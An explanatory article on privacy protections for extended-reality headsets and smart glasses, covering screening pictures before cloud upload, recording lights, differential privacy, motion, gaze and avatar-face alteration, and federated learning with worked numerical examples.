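A headset wearer who asks about a book on a desk has to share a picture of the book, but not of the bank letter beside it. The most direct protection is to remove the letter from the picture before sending it to the cloud. If the cloud service needs some personal data, the headset can alter that data before sending it. A company can also use methods that let it learn from many users without obtaining each person's data.

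### Screening pictures before upload

*PRISM-XR*, the system in which groups create virtual objects by voice, screens pictures on a workstation in the same room as the headsets. A request goes through five steps:

1. The headset records the spoken request, captures one camera image and sends both to the workstation.
2. The workstation turns the speech into text. An object detector lists what is in the image, with each object's name and position.
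3. The workstation sends the request and the list, but no picture, to GPT-4o in the cloud. If the user wants a cube moved next to a chair, the chair's position is enough. If the user asks what colour a keyboard is, the model replies with the rectangle of the picture it needs.
4. The workstation cuts out that rectangle and displays it to the user, who must approve it before the upload.
5. GPT-4o returns an answer or the data for drawing a virtual object.

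The detector doesn't judge what is private. The bank letter stays in the room only because the question was about something else.

The paper reports no accuracy figure for the detector. Its headline figure of nearly 90% is for the cloud model's handling of requests. The researchers ran 15 typical requests ten times each to compare GPT-4o with two models small enough to run on the workstation.

| Result | GPT-4o (cloud) | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B (local) | LLaVA 13B (local) |
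|---|---|---|---|
| Classified the request correctly | 89.3% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| Chose roughly the right area when a picture was needed | 78.6% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Asked for a picture unnecessarily | 1.3% | 15.0% | 95.0% |
| Time | 2.4 s | 3.2 s | 7.0 s |

The screening adds little delay because the detector usually finishes while the user is still speaking. Approving the cropped picture takes longer, adding 1.6 seconds on average to the 7.7 seconds a request already took.

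In a study with 28 participants, each person first sorted 12 kinds of object, such as faces, medicine and identity cards, by sensitivity. At least one highly sensitive object appeared in 53.57% of the original pictures and 7.14% of the cropped ones, probably 15 and 2 out of 28. According to the abstract, the system filtered highly sensitive objects in over 90% of scenarios, but that figure seems to include the 13 pictures that had none before cropping. Cropping removed all such objects from 13 of the other 15 pictures, or 87%. With so few pictures, the true failure rate for pictures with highly sensitive objects could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

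Cropping fails when a sensitive object overlaps the one the user asked about, such as a credit card lying on a book. The user's approval is meant to catch such cases, but some participants approved pictures out of habit without checking them. They suggested drawing boxes around the detected objects in the preview, or covering the card with a virtual mask. The cloud model still receives the list of objects, which could reveal that someone else is in the room. Whoever runs the workstation also has the uncropped picture, so the design suits a home or an office better than a café.

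### Local models, redacted faces and recording lights

Running the model on the wearer's own device avoids uploading the picture but does not hide it from a hostile app on that device. As with the display monitors, this approach is limited by the performance of small models. The two local models in the *PRISM-XR* test were nearly useless for this task, although both are old and newer small models should do better.

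Google's *Private AI Compute* describes an isolated part of Google's cloud, available to some of its phone users, for data that would otherwise stay on the device. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the connecting servers encrypt their memory in segments that only the program using them can read, so even Google should be unable to view the data. Attestation checks that a server is running properly before the phone connects. Users must still trust the chips and the approved software, but not every administrator in the data centre. Pogorelec notes that the service has not yet reached Google's glasses.

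*Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) announced other measures for the glasses in November. The redaction mentioned earlier hides bystanders' faces from Gemini but leaves name badges, documents and screens in the picture. It also applies only to pictures taken to ask Gemini a question, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*. Photos and videos that the wearer saves still show everyone's face.

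Google relies on a recording light for saved photos and videos. Sensors are meant to detect a covered or damaged light and block the camera. Google's app store bans apps that change how the light behaves, identify faces in real time or live-stream to social media from the glasses. The company may disable the glasses of people who break its terms, which forbid recording others without permission. Pogorelec describes the tamper detection and redaction as design intentions for now, and advises testing both features before allowing the glasses near sensitive material.

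A recording light on smart glasses tells bystanders that they are being filmed but leaves them to protect their own privacy. A blind person cannot see the light, and a worker may not want to confront a boss who is wearing the glasses. Google is also researching phone alerts about nearby glasses, but its product director, Juston Payne, told CNN that an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" if people don't know what to do next. Turning the camera off in certain places would require location data, and the wearer could get around the restriction by putting the phone in airplane mode.

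### What differential privacy guarantees

Some data have to leave the headset for the service to work, such as the movements of an avatar. Software can then add random noise, and differential privacy is a way to calculate how much protection the noise gives. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results S:

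Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, including a person's data can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 1, the limit is 2.72 times. A small δ, such as one in a million, allows rare exceptions to the limit.

When δ is 0, the formula also limits what an attacker can learn. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's data are in the dataset, seeing the result can raise that estimate to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.99% for ε = 9.

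If users don't trust the server, each headset can add the noise before sending anything. In this local version, D and D′ are two possible values of one person's data, such as two different heights. A common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. Its scale is

b = sensitivity/ε

where the sensitivity is the largest possible difference between two true values. The standard deviation is √2 × b.

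Suppose an app accepts heights from 1.5 to 2.0 m. With ε = 1, the noise scale equals the 0.5 m range, and the standard deviation is about 0.7 m. More than a third of users would have their height shifted by over half a metre. The software can move out-of-range heights to the nearest limit without weakening the guarantee, because this step doesn't use the true height again. But about 61% of people who are 1.75 m tall would then appear to be exactly 1.5 or 2.0 m.

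This is crude, but it works for an avatar if the software chooses the random offset once and keeps it for the whole session. Other users then see an unusually short or tall avatar that moves smoothly. If the software added fresh noise of the same size to every hand position, the hand would jump by about a metre between frames, and the user could not press a virtual button.

Fresh noise also protects less than it seems to, because an observer can average it away. After 90 readings of a constant height, the error of the average has a standard deviation of only 7.5 cm. Differential privacy accounts for this by simple composition, which adds up the ε of every release. At 90 frames a second and ε = 0.1 per frame, the total is

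90 × 0.1 = 9 per second

A more refined calculation that allows a δ of one in a million gives an ε of about 5.9 after one second, which is still a weak guarantee. Yet the noise in each frame would have a standard deviation of 7 m for the same half-metre range. That would make the app unusable, and the wearer would still lose most of the protection almost at once.

### Altering movements and gaze

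MetaGuard, described as an incognito mode for VR, shifts body measurements such as height and arm length by offsets that stay fixed for a session. This hides the measurements but leaves much of a person's style of movement, which also helps to identify them. Deep Motion Masking disguises the style too, using a neural network to alter movements in real time so that the user performs the same action but is harder to identify. The alterations have to be fast and accurate, because changing the path of a virtual sword in a game can make the player miss.

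The right protection for gaze data depends on how an app uses it. The survey *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023) lists *Kaleido*, a system that sits between the eye tracker and the app and adds noise to gaze positions. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. If a user looks at the middle of a button 3 degrees wide, the noisy position will fall to the left or right of the button 32% of the time. The same noise could be harmless in an app that only needs to know which half of the room the user is looking at. For buttons, the operating system could process the accurate gaze data itself and send the app only the user's selection.

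Published identification rates for such defences are hard to compare because studies test groups of very different sizes. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on protecting XR motion data, with tests on 4 to 56,082 people and a median of 61. If a defence reduces identification to 10%, the attacker does no better than chance in a group of ten, but 5,000 times better than chance in a group of 50,000.

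What the attacker knows about the defence matters just as much. Many tests train the attacker's model on original movements and then give it altered ones. A better-informed attacker can run recordings through the same privacy software and train on the output, or ignore the altered data stream and use another. Such attackers consistently did better in the studies that compared both kinds. But 26 of the 50 papers tested only an attacker who did not know about the defence, and 5 reported results for both.

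The effect on users is also poorly documented. Of the 30 defences that change what happens during live use, only 10 were tested in a user study. Software can measure that a hand is 2 cm out of place, but not whether this makes a trainee surgeon give up on the simulator. Ibragimov and colleagues also found that 42 of the 50 papers address recognition, while only 6 address health and 6 address demographic traits such as age. A defence that stops an app from recognising a player may still let it estimate the player's age.

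None of these software defences hides anything from the headset maker, whose sensors record the original movements. To hide data from the maker, users would have to change their movements or block a sensor, for example by wearing different shoes to alter their gait or covering the eye trackers. Only 3 of the 50 papers study such methods. These methods are tiring or inconvenient, and covering the eye trackers disables every feature that depends on them.

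### A face that resembles its owner

The avatar software by Wilson and colleagues changes a user's face enough to prevent recognition and is designed to keep the person's apparent age, gender, race and expression. It represents the identity features as a direction in a high-dimensional space, where similar faces have similar directions. One version, AvatarLDP, randomly draws a new direction near the original. The smaller the privacy parameter ε, the farther away the new direction tends to be.

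Wilson and colleagues tested this with 3D avatars of 256 people. The table shows how often face recognition identified the right person, and how often software classified the altered face as having the same gender, race and expression as the original.

| Avatar | Person identified | Same gender | Same race | Same expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not altered | 98.05% | 89.06% | 78.91% | 64.06% |
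| ε = 50 | 87.50% | 84.38% | 73.05% | 59.77% |
| ε = 10 | 20.31% | 70.31% | 58.20% | 50.39% |
| ε = 1 | 3.91% | 65.23% | 51.17% | 46.09% |
| Completely random direction | 1.95% | 57.03% | 46.09% | 48.05% |

The protection at ε = 1 is strong, but about half the users would get an avatar that the software classified as a different race. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which users wanted avatars to match their race, gender and age. Many might therefore reject the altered avatars. No users took part in the test, and the classifiers also made errors on unaltered avatars.

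This method's formal guarantee can be much weaker than its measured protection. One face can be up to e^(ε × d) times as likely as another to produce a given result, where d is the distance between their directions and is at most 2. At ε = 1, this factor is at most 7.4. At ε = 10, it can reach 485 million, which guarantees practically nothing, yet identification by ordinary face recognition still fell to about 20%. A system trained on altered avatars might identify people more often, and the guarantee at a large ε does not rule that out.

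The other version, AvatarRotation, rotates the direction by a fixed angle, so every user gets a face that differs from their own by a chosen amount. Identification fell to 16.02% at 60 degrees and to 1.95% at 90 degrees. The method has no formal guarantee. A 180-degree rotation would be unsafe because anyone could undo it by repeating it.

A user must also decide how long to keep an altered face. Changing it at every login makes tracking harder, but friends could not recognise each other. The privacy loss also accumulates, and by simple composition 30 faces at ε = 1 each add up to ε = 30. Keeping one face avoids both problems, but once someone learns whose it is, they can track that person wherever the face is used. The same choice arises with a false height.

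Altering an avatar's face does little to protect its owner's privacy if the avatar keeps the owner's movements and voice. Ibragimov and colleagues cite two tests of this, their own comparison involving 445 people and a study by Aziz and Komogortsev involving 38. They conclude that an attacker can get around protections for eye data by using head movements, and vice versa. The protections therefore have to work together, but no study in their review covers eyes, head, hands, face and body at once.

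### Learning from many headsets without collecting their data

Federated learning keeps recordings on the headsets and sends the company only changes to the model. *Multi-Modal Multi-Task Federated Foundation Models for Next-Generation Extended Reality Systems* (Nadimi, Abdisarabshali and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for large models that combine video, sound, gaze and movement. *Privacy Preservation in Artificial Intelligence and Extended Reality (AI-XR) Metaverses* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and Qadir, 2023) surveys federated learning alongside encryption and differential privacy. These methods hide different information and can be combined.

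| Method | What it hides | From whom | Main cost | Evidence in XR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Recordings | The company's server | Computing, battery and data use on each headset | A detailed design by Nadimi and colleagues |
| Secure aggregation | Each headset's changes to the model | The company's server | Extra messages, and trouble when headsets disconnect | Mostly proposals |
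| Homomorphic encryption | Data during a calculation | Whoever runs the calculation | Much slower computing | Mostly proposals |
| Differentially private training | Whether someone's data were used | Anyone who can use or copy the model | Lower accuracy, above all with few people | A measured result for cybersickness |

Federated learning alone can leak data through the model changes. Suppose that a simple model multiplies sensor readings x by weights θ to predict a sickness score y. If it trains on one example with the usual squared error, the change to the weights is proportional to

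(θ · x − y) × x

The change to the model is just the readings multiplied by a single number. Larger models and more examples mix the data, but Nadimi and colleagues warn that changes can still reveal sensitive information unless the system adds differential privacy or encryption.

XR devices cannot all train identical models because their sensors differ. Smart glasses may have only a camera and microphones, while a headset such as the Vision Pro also tracks eyes, hands and depth. One proposed design gives each type of sensor its own module and connects the modules to a shared core. Training would also compete with the XR app for battery, memory and bandwidth. The design is plausible, but a trial on real headsets would have to show how often they could train without overheating or draining their batteries.

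Secure aggregation hides each headset's changes by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose that three headsets want to report 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one headset adds and the other subtracts. With secrets of 50, 20 and 30, they send:

- 4 + 50 + 20 = 74
- 7 − 50 + 30 = −13
- 1 − 20 − 30 = −49

The server learns the total, 12, but not the three reports. If one headset disconnects before sending, its secrets do not cancel, so a real system needs a way to recover them. The total can also reveal too much when the group is small. With two headsets, for example, either owner can subtract their own report from the total to get the other's. The server cannot inspect individual reports for poisoning.

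Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data it cannot read. In the simplest kind, the server combines two encrypted numbers to get their encrypted sum, which only the key holder can decrypt. More capable kinds also allow multiplication, so a server could run a small model on encrypted gaze data and return an encrypted prediction.

Calculations on encrypted data are far slower than ordinary ones. If encryption slowed them by a factor of 1,000, for example, the cybersickness model by Kundu and colleagues would take 1.8 seconds instead of 1.8 milliseconds. That might be acceptable, since sickness builds up gradually, but an answer about an exit that normally takes one second would take almost 17 minutes. Measurements of the overhead on headsets are hard to find. Bozkir and colleagues used a related technique, randomised encoding, to estimate gaze, but with synthetic images and no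 participants.

### Differentially private training

Hiding the data during training does not stop the finished model from revealing who took part. Differentially private training addresses this by limiting each person's influence. In every training step, the software calculates the change that each person's data would make to the weights. It shortens any change longer than a limit C, adds the changes together, adds random noise and divides by the number of people, n:

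average change = (sum of shortened changes + noise)/n

The noise is usually Gaussian, with a standard deviation proportional to C, so it can mask the largest contribution one person could make. Each step uses up some of the total ε, as each frame did in the motion example.

This works much better with large groups because the noise stays the same size while the sum grows. For example, suppose a model has 10,000 weights, the limit is 1 and the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 1. With 27 people, the number in the cybersickness dataset mentioned earlier, the noise in the average change has a length of about 3.7, while the useful part can be no longer than 1. With 10,000 people, the noise has a length of only 0.01. The noise therefore does the most damage in small studies of patients, which need this protection most.

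Developers can reduce the damage by limiting the influence of each recording instead of each person, but this gives each person a weaker guarantee. If someone contributed 100 recordings, each protected with ε = 0.1, the guarantee for that person weakens to ε = 10.

This distinction matters for the University of Missouri result, in which differential privacy made attacks on cybersickness models less successful. CPS-VO gives no ε or accuracy figures and doesn't specify whether the method protected each person or each recording. If the guarantee was ε = 1 for each person, with δ = 0, no attack could be right more than about 73% of the time on an equal mix of participants and outsiders. If it was ε = 10, the limit would be above 99.99%, and the lower success rate would show only that the attacks the team tried had become less effective.
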